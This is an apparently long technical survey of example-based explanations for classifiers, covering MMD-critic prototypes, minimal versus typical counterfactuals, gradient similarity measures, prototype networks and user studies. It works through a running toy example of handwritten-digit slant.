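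Stefanowski and his co-workers instead run several methods and discard any candidate that another matches or beats on every criterion and beats on at least one. For the query 14, the candidates might be 15.54, 17, 18 and 19, judged by the size of the change and their average similarity to class B. The member at 19 is discarded because 17 is just as similar to class B and requires a smaller change. If the user wants a single candidate, the method picks the remaining one nearest to an imaginary ideal with the best value on every criterion. With both criteria rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that is 17. A different scaling or a third criterion could change the result, so the procedure makes the choice explicit but doesn't show that there was a single right answer.

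### From single cases to a whole class

If one counterfactual describes one stretch of the boundary, a large collection might describe the whole class. This partly works in the running example. The minimal edits for the six members of class A range from about 1.5 to 14.5 degrees, but all end at the same point, so a user could infer that the classifier puts everything above 15.5 in class B. Räz points out that someone who has a full description of a model's behaviour no longer needs the individual counterfactuals, because they all follow from it.

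The rule gives the boundary of class A, but not where its members lie. Nearest unlike neighbours do not show this either. All six members of class A have the same nearest unlike neighbour, 17, and all three members of class B have 14, the least typical member of class A. Someone who collected the neighbours of all nine members would see only two cases, one on either side of the boundary.

With images, nobody could infer a rule from thousands of separate edits, so researchers have looked for ways to summarise them. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) produce a short list of rules, each of which names a subgroup and a change that would alter the prediction for many of its members. Ley and colleagues (2023) look for one direction of change that a whole group can share, and move each case along it as far as necessary. Class A shows why the distance should vary. A single shift large enough for every member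 would have to exceed 14.5 degrees and would carry the member at 14 past 28.5, far beyond any real member of class B. A shift of 8 degrees would move only half the class across the boundary.

Amgoud and Cooper's theorem implies that such a summary cannot always rely on features that every member of the class shares. It is reasonable to divide the class into subgroups, but a more varied class needs a longer list of them. Stefanowski also warns that explanations made for a fixed model become outdated as data and models change, so counterfactuals gathered over a year might describe several different boundaries.

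A summary of this kind could still help the clerk. It might show that a 5 becomes a 6 when its belly closes and a 3 when its upper stroke moves to the right, which the clerk would have to work out if given only prototypes. But the ordinary 5s in such a display would be the queries, not the edits. Someone would have to choose them, and MMD-critic could do that. With its prototypes 2, 8 and 14 as the queries for class A, a user would see the main forms of the class and how far each is from the boundary, about 13.5, 7.5 and 1.5 degrees.

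## Whether the examples describe the data or the model

If the clerk's office replaced its classifier with a worse one, MMD-critic would still select 2, 8 and 14 as the prototypes of class A, because it uses only the cases and their true labels. Likewise, it would select the same prototypes for two classifiers that disagree about which digits are 5s.

This is a problem for anyone who offers the prototypes as an explanation of a classifier, but not for exploring a data set, which was the original aim of Kim and colleagues. Two years later, in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (Khanna, Kim and colleagues, 2018), all three inventors of MMD-critic acknowledged that the method can be used to explore data but "has not been extended for explaining a model". *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) likewise contrasts MMD-critic,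 which represents a data set, with a method for finding training examples that capture how a model represents each class.

Counterfactuals depend on the classifier by definition, so a program has to run the classifier to find one. A nearest unlike neighbour depends on the classifier only if "unlike" refers to the predicted class. If it refers to the true label, the program would return the same case for every classifier.

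### Selecting by predicted label

The simplest way to involve the classifier is to run MMD-critic on the cases that the classifier assigns to a class, whatever their true labels. In this example, class A is the same as before and class B is at 17, 18 and 19. A classifier with its boundary at 15.5 classifies all nine cases correctly, while one with its boundary at 11.5 wrongly puts the 5 at 14 in class B. The table shows three prototypes for class A and two for class B, with the lower member given when two tie.

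| | Boundary at 15.5 | Boundary at 11.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Class A prototypes, true labels | 2, 8, 14 | 2, 8, 14 |
| Class B prototypes, true labels | 18, 17 | 18, 17 |
| Class A prototypes, predicted labels | 2, 8, 14 | 2, 8, 1 |
| Class B prototypes, predicted labels | 18, 17 | 18, 14 |
| Nearest unlike neighbour of 9, predicted labels | 17 | 14 |
| Minimal edit of 9 | just over 15.5 | just over 11.5 |

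With predicted labels, the misread 5 becomes a prototype of class B, and anyone who recognises it as a 5 has found the error. Poché and colleagues describe an even simpler check, which is to run the classifier on the ordinary prototypes and criticisms. The classifier with its boundary at 11.5 would misclassify the prototype at 14.

Both checks can miss rare errors. The 5 at 14 became a prototype because it makes up a quarter of the predicted class B. One misread digit among a thousand would probably not become a prototype, and the witness function at that digit would be too small to make it a likely criticism.

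Predicted labels also show only which cases lie on each side of the boundary. Any boundary between 9 and 14 gives the same prototypes, shown in the right-hand column, whereas the minimal edit changes with the boundary. *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) uses more information from the classifier by repeatedly nudging each photograph's pixels in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Photographs still classified correctly after ten steps become prototypes, and those misclassified after one step become criticisms. The paper reports that this selection outperformed MMD-critic in its study. However, the cases that are hardest to push over the boundary need not be common. In class A the 5 at 1 would be the hardest, although the 5 at 2 is more typical.

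### Selecting in the classifier's latent space

Two classifiers can make the same predictions for different reasons. Suppose that a network has learned to rely on stroke thickness and ignore slant, perhaps because the class B digits in its training set came from people with thick pens. On some scale, the 5s in class A have these thicknesses:

| Slant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
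| Thickness | 1 | 8 | 14 | 2 | 9 | 3 |

The thicknesses are the same six numbers as the slants in a different order, so the earlier arithmetic still applies. If MMD-critic measures similarity by thickness, it picks the thicknesses 2, 8 and 14, which belong to the 5s with slants of 8, 2 and 3. The heavily slanted 5 is no longer a prototype, and two of the three prototypes are upright 5s with almost the same slant. Since MMD-critic avoids near-duplicates, the network must be separating these two by something other than slant. If the network's boundary lies at a thickness of 15.5, the 5 closest to being misread is the upright one with thick strokes, which prototypes chosen by slant would not have suggested.

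Measuring similarity inside the model is an older idea than MMD-critic. Poché and colleagues trace it to Caruana and others, who in 1999 proposed comparing cases by the activity of a network's last hidden layer, the one just before the output. The Xplique library makes this easy with MMD-critic. The user names a layer, and the library runs every case through the network up to that layer and measures distances between the results. The example code in DEEL's documentation uses the last convolutional layer, which comes late in an image network.

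The layer has to come from the classifier that the user wants to explain. The ImageNet experiment with dogs used a network's latent space only to compare photographs, not to explain how that network classified dogs.

### Comparing gradients

A third approach compares the effects that two examples would have on the network during training. The gradient for an example is a list with one number per weight, showing how the error on that example would change if the weight changed slightly. Grad-Cos is the cosine of the angle between two such lists:

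Grad-Cos(a, b) = g(a)·g(b) / (|g(a)| |g(b)|)

It is 1 if both examples would push the weights in the same direction, 0 if the pushes are unrelated, and −1 if they are opposite.

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, show what this measures in logistic regression, a simple classifier with no hidden layers. There Grad-Cos is the product of two cosines. One compares the inputs. The other compares the residuals, which are the predicted probabilities minus the right answer. Suppose the query is a 5 to which the classifier gives probabilities of 0.2 for a 3, 0.7 for a 5 and 0.1 for an 8. Its residual is 0.2, −0.3, 0.1. Three invented examples compare with it as follows:

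| Example | Probabilities for 3, 5, 8 | Residual | Cosine with the query's residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 5 that looks a little like a 3 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.3, −0.4, 0.1 | 1.00 |
| A 5 that looks a little like an 8 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.1, −0.4, 0.3 | 0.89 |
| A 3 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.79 |

Grad-Cos therefore groups examples partly by their class and partly by the classes the classifier often mistakes them for. A set of prototypes chosen this way might include one 5 for each digit that the classifier often mistakes 5s for.

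Grad-Cos is the dot product of two gradients, each rescaled to length 1, so with Grad-Cos as MMD-critic's kernel, MMD would match only the average of the rescaled gradients and not their whole distribution. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) use the two separately. They choose prototypes with MMD-critic, then use Grad-Cos to measure how close edited images come to them.

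Khanna and colleagues built gradients into the selection itself. Their Fisher kernel compares two cases by multiplying their gradients, after adjusting for how gradients vary across the data. A greedy algorithm then picks a weighted set of training cases to represent the model's behaviour on any chosen group of test cases. In a toy example with points of two colours, an ordinary Gaussian kernel treats the points nearest a chosen point as most similar to it, whatever their colour. The Fisher kernel from a fitted model also takes colour into account, so it gives different neighbours.

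### Randomising the weights

All three replies use the classifier, but using it does not guarantee a faithful explanation, one that reflects how the classifier reaches its answers. Hanawa and colleagues adapted a test that Adebayo and others had proposed in 2018 for saliency maps, which highlight the important parts of an image. It works as follows:

1. Train a network, and keep a second copy with random weights.
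2. For one query, rank all the training examples by similarity according to the trained network.
3. Rank them again according to the random network.
4. Compute the correlation between the two rankings.

A correlation near 0 means that the ranking depends on what the network has learned, while a correlation of 1 means that the network makes no difference, so the examples cannot explain the network. Ranking by distance between raw inputs always gives a correlation of exactly 1 because it doesn't use the network, and MMD-critic run on pixels and true labels would fail for the same reason.

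Hanawa and colleagues also used two tests of whether an explanation would seem sensible to a user. The first required the most similar training example to belong to the class that the model predicted for the query. For the second, they randomly merged the original classes into two broad ones and trained a model on those. The training example most similar to a cat then had to be another cat, even if the model had learned only a broad class that also contained ships. They tried 14 similarity measures on images, text and tabular data, with 500 queries in each of ten runs. The table gives average success rates for five of the measures.

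| Measure | Passed the randomisation test? | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | No | 62% | 64% |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Yes | 88% | 63% |
| Distance across all hidden layers | No | 85% | 69% |
| Fisher kernel | Yes | 23% | 18% |
| Grad-Cos | Yes | 99.6% | 75% |

Half of the 14 measures failed the randomisation test, including some that use the network's hidden layers. On the digits and one of the tables, some of these correlations were above 0.7. This is probably because a network with random weights still tends to place similar inputs close together, so a latent space can reflect the data even when the network has learned nothing. Anyone who runs MMD-critic in a latent space should therefore check the layer they choose. The last hidden layer passed, but it was no better than raw inputs at finding the right subclass. If a layer discards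 the differences within a class, prototypes chosen in it cannot show the forms the class takes.

The Fisher kernel did poorly because a few training examples have very large gradients, and the kernel rated them as most similar to almost every query. Grad-Cos avoids this by ignoring the size of the gradients, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. But its 99.6% in the class test is weaker evidence than its subclass result, because the residuals contain the class labels. Two examples with the same label can never have residuals that point in opposite directions, which gives Grad-Cos an advantage in the class test that distances in a hidden layer lack.

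### Testing a set of prototypes

These tests rank examples for one query, and there seems to be no published version for the sets that MMD-critic selects. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, covers a related test in which researchers retrain the model on shuffled labels. The review found this test reported only for explanations that score features, but says the idea could extend to any type of explanation.

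One could test MMD-critic by selecting prototypes in the latent space of a trained network, selecting them again with random weights, and comparing the two sets. Counting the prototypes they share would not be enough. For class A, the sets {2, 8, 14} and {1, 3, 8} score almost the same but share only one member, so a trivial change could swap one for the other. The comparison would also require knowing how much the prototypes change between two ordinary training runs. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) measures this by retraining the model several times and averaging the distances between the old and new prototypes.

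The same paper warns against judging prototypes by how well they match the data. If a model has learned its task badly, prototypes that are faithful to the model should look wrong. The 5 at 14 is a bad example of class B, but it accurately shows what the classifier with its boundary at 11.5 does.

Prototypes can depend on the weights, and so pass a randomisation test, yet still give a misleading picture of the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check must be able to refute the explanation, and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. A more demanding check is whether the prototypes predict the classifier's answers on other cases. For the classifier with its boundary at 11.5, a nearest-prototype rule based on predicted labels puts the boundary at 11 and agrees with the classifier on all nine cases. The same rule based on true labels puts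 the boundary at 15.5 and disagrees with the classifier about the 5 at 14.

*Learning to Explain* (2025) applies this kind of check to large language models that classify text. It trains a simpler model to imitate the language model's answers by comparing sentences with prototypes. The paper reports better results than rival explanations on all its measures of faithfulness, across four language models. Close agreement shows that the simpler model predicts the language model's answers well, but the language model may reach them in a different way.

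The measures also need testing. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) made explanations progressively more random and found that only one of three faithfulness measures reliably gave them lower scores.

### Networks that compute with prototypes

Some researchers avoid the problem by building classifiers that use prototypes to reach their answers. In 2018, Li and colleagues published a network that classifies an image by its distances from learned prototypes in latent space. ProtoPNet, from 2019, compares parts of images, so it can match a bird's beak with one prototype and its breast with another. A prototype in these networks starts as a list of numbers that training adjusts, not as a data point.

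Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, describe how ProtoPNet classifies an image:

1. A network turns the image into a grid and describes each location in it by a list of numbers.
2. Each prototype is compared with every location, and only the best match counts.
3. The network multiplies each prototype's best score by a weight for each class and adds up the results.

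The similarity between a location and a prototype at distance d is log((d + 1)/(d + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for a perfect match, 0.69 at distance 1 and 0.29 at distance 3, so close matches dominate the total. During training, the method replaces each prototype with the latent representation of the nearest patch from a training image of its class, so the network can show a real piece of a photograph for every prototype.

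The prototypes are part of the calculation, so the original objection to MMD-critic does not apply. But a viewer can still misunderstand why the network found two patches similar. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* by adding imperceptible noise to photographs of birds. The network then matched a prototype of a bird's head to the stomach of the bird in the photograph, with a higher score than it had given the real head, though it still named the species correctly.

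In their other experiment, which involved no deliberate attack, they compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves marks that people barely notice. When they gave the network clean test photographs of those species, the similarity scores and accuracy both fell sharply. The network had been relying partly on the compression marks, while its explanations showed only patches of bird. This result is the more worrying one because a hospital could easily collect scans of healthy and sick patients from different machines. Hoffmann and colleagues present their findings as a call for caution and do not dispute that such networks are generally useful. They also found that training on altered images makes the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

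One remedy is to test the similarity score. Poché and colleagues describe a method by Nauta and others that changes one property of an image, such as its hue or shape, and measures how much the score changes. This kind of test could have exposed the problem in the JPEG experiment, but only if someone had thought to vary the compression.

Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers from 2019 to 2025 and describe the gap between human and computed similarity as unresolved. In one example they reproduce, a network gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to pairs of patches that may look quite different to people. *Tversky Neural Networks* (2025) replaces distance with a measure from psychology to try to close the gap. The measure weighs the features that two things share against those that only one has. The learned prototype for a 7 combines two features that people can name, a serif at the upper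 left and a bar across the middle.

*Engram Memory Network* (2026) reports prototypes about 17% more similar to the query than those of the best earlier method, averaged over five data sets. It measures similarity with two automatic scores designed to approximate human perception, on the grounds that asking people would be impractical. Closer resemblance should make an explanation more convincing, but Hoffmann and colleagues' JPEG results suggest that it may not make the explanation more accurate.

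## Whether a counterfactual should be close or typical

If a classifier reads a 5 as a 3, a small edit to the top stroke may change its answer, though the digit may still look more like a 3. Further editing could make the image a 5 that anyone would recognise. Supporters of the smaller edit want the viewer to see exactly what changed the answer, while supporters of the larger one doubt that people learn much about 5s from an image that hardly looks like one.

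The disagreement is easier to see with two features. The 5 with a slant of 14 has a stroke thickness of 3, as in the previous section. Suppose that the members of class B, with slants of 17, 18 and 19, have thicknesses of 10, 11 and 12, and that the classifier uses only slant, with its boundary at 15.5. Three possible counterfactuals for the query are:

| Counterfactual | Slant | Thickness |
|---|---|---|
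| Minimal edit | just over 15.5 | 3 |
| Nearest unlike neighbour | 17 | 10 |
| Prototype of class B | 18 | 11 |

The minimal edit shows that a change in slant is enough, but its strokes are thinner than those of any member of class B. The prototype shows what class B looks like, but a viewer could easily conclude from it that thickness affects the classifier's answer.

### A loss that pulls towards the other class

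Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, look for a compromise, a counterfactual that is close to the original case but also resembles the cases in its new class. In their example, a model predicts that a house is worth less than £500,000, and adding bedrooms alone would raise the prediction above that figure. But most houses in the higher price range also have more floor space, so a small house with many bedrooms would be unusual among them.

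For a query x and a change δ, their method minimises:

L = c·L_pred + β·L₁ + L₂ + L_AE + L_proto

- **L_pred** is the score of the query's original class minus the highest score of any other class. For the query 14, with scores of 0.82 for class A and 0.18 for class B, it is 0.64. It becomes negative when class B takes the lead, but cannot fall below a limit, −κ, so the search gains nothing from making the classifier ever more certain. The number c sets the weight of this term.
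- **L₁ and L₂** keep the edit small. L₁ adds up the absolute changes and L₂ adds up their squares. At each step, the algorithm also sets any change smaller than β to zero, so that fewer features change.
- **L_AE** is the autoencoder penalty from CEM, which rises when the changed input looks unlike the training data in general.
- **L_proto** is θ times the squared distance, in the autoencoder's latent space, between the changed input and a point that represents the new class.

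L_AE cannot replace L_proto. An autoencoder trained on all ten digits may reconstruct a slightly altered 5 very well because the image still looks like a 5. The L_AE penalty is then low, even if the classifier now labels the image a 3.

Van Looveren and Klaise call the point in L_proto a prototype, but it is usually an average and not a data point, so "guide point" is a clearer name here. The method works as follows:

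1. Run the classifier on a sample of training cases and sort them by predicted class.
2. For each class other than the query's, find the K cases whose encodings are closest to the query's, and average those encodings.
3. Choose the class whose average is closest to the query. That average is the guide point.
4. Adjust the query in small steps to reduce the loss.
5. Among all the steps at which the predicted class had changed, return the one with the smallest edit.

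The running example shows why the last step matters. Suppose the encoding of a digit is just its slant and thickness, and K is 3. The guide point then has a slant of 18 and a thickness of 11. If θ is 1 and the loss contains only L₂ and L_proto, the loss is lowest halfway between the query and the guide point, at a slant of 16 and a thickness of 7. But the search crosses the boundary before it gets there, and the method returns the crossing point, which has a slant just over 15.5 and a thickness of about 6.

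The guide point therefore influences the direction of the edit more than its length. If slant were the only feature, the method would return almost the same answer as a minimal edit. With thickness as a second feature, the result is closer to class B than the minimal edit is, but it includes a change in thickness that has no effect on the prediction.

### How the guide point differs from an MMD-critic prototype

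MMD-critic selects real cases that viewers can look at. A guide point is a list of numbers in latent space, and the average of five encodings may not match any digit a person has written. MMD-critic normally uses true labels, while the guide point depends on the model because it uses the classifier's predictions.

A larger difference is that the guide point depends on the query. For example, the query could be the member of class B at 17, with slant again the only feature and class A as the target for the counterfactual. If K is 1, the guide point is 14, the least typical member of class A. If K is 2, it is 11.5, the average of 14 and 9, and no member of class A is within two degrees of it. It represents the whole class only when K is 6, and then it is the mean, about 6.2. MMD-critic's first prototype for class A is 2 for every query.

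Van Looveren and Klaise set K to 5 on MNIST, where each class has thousands of images. Their guide points therefore represent the nearest part of the new class and may be far from its centre. This is sensible for a method that also tries to keep edits small, but the resulting counterfactuals are less typical of the class than the phrase "guided by prototypes" suggests.

They also offer a version for when no encoder is available, which uses the k-th nearest real case in each class, measured on the original features. With k = 1, the guide point is the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest real case with a different predicted label.

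### Whether the guide point helps

Van Looveren and Klaise introduced a score called IM1 to measure typicality. They trained a separate autoencoder on each class, then used the autoencoders for the original and new classes to reconstruct the counterfactual. IM1 is the error of the new class's autoencoder divided by that of the original class's autoencoder. A value below 1 means the counterfactual looks more like the new class than the original one.

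They generated 1,500 counterfactuals for MNIST digits with each of six versions of the loss. All six included L₁ and L₂.

| Other terms in the loss | Seconds per counterfactual | Average IM1 |
|---|---|---|
| L_pred | 13.1 | 1.56 |
| L_pred and L_AE | 8.4 | 1.36 |
| L_pred and L_proto | 3.1 | 1.16 |
| L_pred, L_AE and L_proto | 2.3 | 1.21 |
| L_proto | 1.9 | 1.10 |
| L_AE and L_proto | 4.0 | 1.19 |

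The guide point improved IM1 more than the autoencoder penalty did, and it made the search several times faster. It can also replace L_pred, which saves a lot of computation when a program can only query the classifier. Estimating the slope of L_pred for a 28 by 28 image takes 1,568 calls to the classifier at every step. Without L_pred, the search makes one call per step, to check whether the prediction has changed.

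However, every average in the table is above 1, so even the best version's images tended, by this score, to resemble their original class slightly more than their new one. The version with neither L_AE nor L_proto made the fewest and smallest changes, so the improvement in typicality came with a loss of closeness.

In one of their illustrations, the original image is a 5. Without the guide point, the method produced an image that the classifier labelled 3 but still looked like a 5, with an IM1 of 1.81. With the guide point, it produced a more convincing image, of a 6, with an IM1 of 1.04. The guided method had moved to the class that was easiest to reach, which doesn't help someone who wants to know why the original wasn't classified as a 3.

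The benefit is clearer in the test on breast cancer data, which describes cell nuclei with 30 measurements. The guided edits were more likely to change related measurements together, such as the mean radius and the largest radius. A doctor would find that more believable than a change in only one of them. The average IM1 also fell from 2.07 to 0.94.

Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, tested the method again on several MNIST networks and requested counterfactuals for every possible target class. It again had a better IM1 than a simple method based on Wachter and colleagues' loss (1.08 against 1.60), but its edits were more than four times as large (23.7 against 5.4), and it did worse on two other measures of plausibility. One was Moran's I, which is high when neighbouring pixels have similar values and low when an image is full of scattered specks. The guided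 images averaged 0.50 and the simple method's 0.68. One guided attempt to turn a 7 into a 3 left a checkerboard pattern in a corner.

The task may explain some of this, because it was harder than the one in the original experiment, which let the method pick the nearest class. But an image can also move towards a class in latent space and look worse to a person. Kareem and colleagues conclude that plausibility measures do not consistently agree.

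### How people edit misread digits

Algorithms can produce either kind of counterfactual, so Delaney and colleagues studied which kind people make. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2022 and in a journal in 2023. They trained a network that classified 98.93% of the MNIST test digits correctly, then randomly selected 50 of the 107 digits it got wrong.

Forty-two computer science students at University College Dublin edited all 50 digits with an on-screen pen and eraser. For each digit, the screen showed both the correct label and the program's label, for example that the image was a 5 and the program had labelled it a 3. Half the students were told to make changes that would help the program label the image correctly, and the other half were told to make the smallest changes needed.

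A pilot with five students used 30 misclassified doodles of bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas. The two groups of students made 2,250 edits altogether. The researchers gave the same images to four algorithms: Wachter and colleagues' minimal edit, CEM, the prototype-guided method and REVISE.

#### Distance

On the digits, people made significantly larger changes than the minimal edit, CEM and the prototype-guided method did (p < 0.001). REVISE made changes about as large as people's by one distance measure and larger by another. Students told to change as little as possible made smaller edits than the other students, but still larger ones than the algorithms did. The results for the doodles were much the same.

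One doodle was a helicopter that the network had labelled a mushroom. People added rotor blades, while three of the algorithms made barely visible changes to a few pixels and REVISE found no counterfactual. People also completed an unfinished pizza that the network had labelled a mushroom. In both experiments, people added marks more often than they erased them.

#### Representativeness

Delaney and colleagues then measured how well the results represented the new class. Each cell below gives the value for digits, then for doodles, with the best values in bold.

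| Measure | People | Minimal edit | CEM | Prototype-guided | REVISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence (higher is better) | **0.94** / **0.71** | 0.62 / 0.34 | 0.59 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.16 |
| Variation in confidence (lower is better) | **0.11** / 0.15 | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.33 / 0.13 | 0.30 / 0.21 | 0.23 / **0.03** |
| IM1 (lower is better) | **0.98** / 1.02 | 1.01 / 1.06 | 1.00 / 1.10 | 1.01 / 1.03 | 1.04 / **0.99** |
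| Local density (higher is better) | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.06 | **0.32** / **0.12** |
| Value as training examples (higher is better) | **50.1** / **56.0** | 42.7 / 41.3 | 43.2 / 41.5 | 49.3 / 45.9 | 45.8 / 49.4 |

The researchers measured confidence by running the network many times with different neurons switched off at random. Local density is how crowded the area around an image is compared with the areas around its neighbours. For the last row, the researchers trained a nearest-neighbour classifier on only the counterfactuals.

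People's edits scored best on six of the ten comparisons. REVISE had the best local density on both sets of images, and the prototype-guided method also beat people on that measure. REVISE scored better than people on the doodles for IM1 and for variation in confidence, but its figures cover only the doodles for which it found an answer, and it failed on many. Its low variation also means little because its average confidence was only 0.16.

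The confidence scores partly repeat the distance results, because an algorithm that stops just past the boundary will leave the network unsure. The last row looks more impressive than it is because it gives each accuracy as a percentage of the 75.57% accuracy that 50 MMD-critic prototypes achieved for the digits. The actual accuracy was about 38% for the digits people edited and about 37% for the prototype-guided method.

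#### Similarity to prototypes

To test this more directly, Delaney and colleagues used MMD-critic to select prototypes of each new class and Grad-Cos to measure how similar the edits were to those prototypes. On both digits and doodles, people's edits were more similar to the prototypes than any algorithm's edits were. The researchers conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that draw on prototypes of the other class over minimal changes near the boundary.

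### How far the editing study supports typical counterfactuals

The results show that these students did not make minimal edits, but several features of the study make it hard to tell whether people need typical counterfactuals as explanations. Except where the text names a source, the objections below do not come from the published papers.

Each algorithm gave one counterfactual per image, while up to 42 people edited the same image. To compare them one to one, Delaney and colleagues averaged the human edits of each image before scoring them. Averaging alone can make edits look more typical. If one person changed the slant of a digit to 17 and another to 19, each edit would have an average similarity of 0.58 to class B under the kernel from the earlier sections, while their average, 18, would have an average similarity of 0.74. Averaging could also make edits look less typical, since combining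 strokes drawn in slightly different places produces a grey smudge.

The distance result does not have this problem. An average image can't be farther from the query than the individual edits are on average, so averaging makes human edits look smaller, if anything. The researchers have published their data, so someone could score each edit separately and then average the scores. Until then, the evidence that people make large edits is stronger than the evidence that they make typical ones.

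Participants also knew the correct label and were told to help the program, which is closer to correcting a digit than to explaining why the classifier misread it. If a machine misreads someone's 5, they will probably write it again more clearly, with no reason to stop at the first version the machine might accept. The classifier had also misread every image, so making an image more typical restored what its writer had intended. There is no such intention to restore when a bank correctly applies its rules and refuses Alice a loan.

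Delaney and colleagues describe no step in which participants saw how the classifier responded to their edits. Without this feedback, students who tried to make the smallest possible change could not know where the boundary was, so it was safer to change too much than too little. An algorithm can check the classifier's output after every step. The gap between people and algorithms therefore reflects a difference in information, as well as any difference between what people consider a good explanation and what the algorithms are designed to produce.

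In the abstract of a later version, Delaney and colleagues propose that different "explanation goals" account for the gap between human and machine edits. That seems right. But even if people make typical counterfactuals when they want to explain something, they may not learn most from them. People who know a subject well often give explanations that beginners cannot use, so what beginners learn has to be measured separately.

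### Learning from the closest change

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, by Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, measured learning directly. In an online game called the Alien Zoo, players chose how many leaves of five plants to feed a group of aliens. The group grew on a good diet and shrank on a bad one, but players did not know what made a diet good. Growth depended on the amount of plant 2, but only if the diet also had one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 made no difference.

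The game had 12 rounds, and after every second round, players saw what they could have fed the aliens for a better result. One group saw the smallest change that would have helped, while the other saw "plausible" counterfactuals, which had to be cases from the model's training data. For example, the smallest change might have been to add two leaves of plant 2, while the nearest suitable training case might also have differed from the player's choice in the amounts of plants 1 and 3.

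Kuhl and colleagues expected participants to learn more from the plausible counterfactuals. They recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2021 and analysed 74 of them, 40 in the closest group and 34 in the plausible group. The others had failed checks for speed, attention or careless answers.

The closest group did better, but the difference across all rounds was not significant (p = 0.112). The group's advantage changed over the course of the game (p = 0.017 for the interaction between group and round), and the researchers report significant differences in rounds 11 and 12. The round 11 result is doubtful because its p-value of 0.012 appears to be uncorrected, and correcting it for 12 rounds would raise it to about 0.14. The difference in round 12 would remain significant.

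Other measures did not favour the closest group. Both groups chose equally quickly and rated the explanations similarly. When asked which plants mattered, players in the plausible group got 3.21 of the five right on average, while those in the closest group got 2.85. That difference was not significant, but only the plausible group did significantly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that novices don't know what is likely in an alien world, so a case from the data seems no more realistic to them than any other. A counterfactual close to their own choice may feel more plausible and be easier to process. It may also motivate them by making them feel that they only just missed a better result.

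The game probably gave the closest changes an advantage. Players earned a high score by improving their last diet and repeating what worked, and a small change to that diet helps them do this. They could score well without understanding the rule, and their answers to the question about relevant plants suggest that many did.

A more basic problem with using this study against typical counterfactuals is that no diet in its data was more typical than any other. The researchers built the data set from every possible combination of plants, each repeated equally often, and trained the model on a random sample of it. The "plausible" counterfactuals were therefore real cases, but there was no dense centre or common form for them to represent. The study gives a reason to prefer minimal edits over nearest real cases when novices want to improve a result, but it did not test typical counterfactuals.

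### Close by whose measure?

An applicant who has to act on a counterfactual has another reason to prefer a close one, since smaller changes should take less effort. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) tested how well the usual distance reflects that effort. They used imaginary loan applications whose five features were income, credit score, employment, education and loan size.

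In a pilot, 20 people compared pairs of counterfactuals for 20 refused loan applications. One option was closer by the standard measure, which divides each change by the feature's range and adds up the results. The other was closer by a measure that gave more weight to changes the researchers considered difficult. People chose the first option 63.81% of the time, often because they disagreed with the researchers about which changes were difficult. One participant would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than asked for a smaller loan.

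The main study therefore learned a separate set of weights for each person. In one interview, 41 people made 25 choices between counterfactuals, which the researchers used to estimate how difficult each person found each kind of change. The personal distance between an application x and a counterfactual x′ is:

d(x, x′) = Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Suppose one counterfactual reduces the loan by 10% of its range and another raises income by 5% of its range. The standard measure gives distances of 0.10 and 0.05, so the income change is closer. For someone who finds changing income three times as hard as changing the loan, weighting by difficulty raises the income distance to 0.15, so the smaller loan is closer.

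In a second interview, participants saw 15 pairs of options, with one option closer by the standard measure and the other closer by their own weights. They chose the latter 80.2% of the time. They also had limits on the changes they would consider. One ruled out raising a credit score above 780, and another ruled out a rise in income of more than 20%. Rounding the suggested figures made almost no difference to their choices.

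The researchers combined both findings in a model that first removes any counterfactual beyond a person's limits and then picks the closest remaining one, using that person's weights to measure distance. It predicted 27 of 32 choices. They warn that this result may be too optimistic because they designed the model using the same study.

These results count against the standard distance but support a more personal form of closeness. They do not compare closeness with typicality, because participants were not offered the option of seeing a typical successful applicant. Participants also imagined being refused a loan and chose what they would be willing to do, so their choices do not show what they had learned about the bank's classifier. Many may have been students, since the researchers recruited partly through university mailing lists.

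Other studies of people's opinions give mixed support to the standard distance. In 2024 work that Choudhury and colleagues cite, Tominaga and others found that people's willingness to accept a counterfactual did not correlate with its closeness or the number of features it changed. In studies that Delaney and colleagues review, Förster and others found that people rated counterfactuals from a method designed to make them coherent as more typical, realistic and suitable than those from a method like Wachter's.

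Ratings alone cannot decide the question, because people may like an explanation without learning from it. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) describes the opposite case, an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals helped people predict a model's decisions but did not reliably make them more confident.

### An experiment to compare the two

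A fair test would show different people different counterfactuals for the same queries, then ask everyone the same questions with the counterfactuals hidden. The class to be explained would need both common and rare forms, unlike the diets in the Alien Zoo. Using unfamiliar symbols as well as digits would also help, because people already know what a typical 5 looks like.

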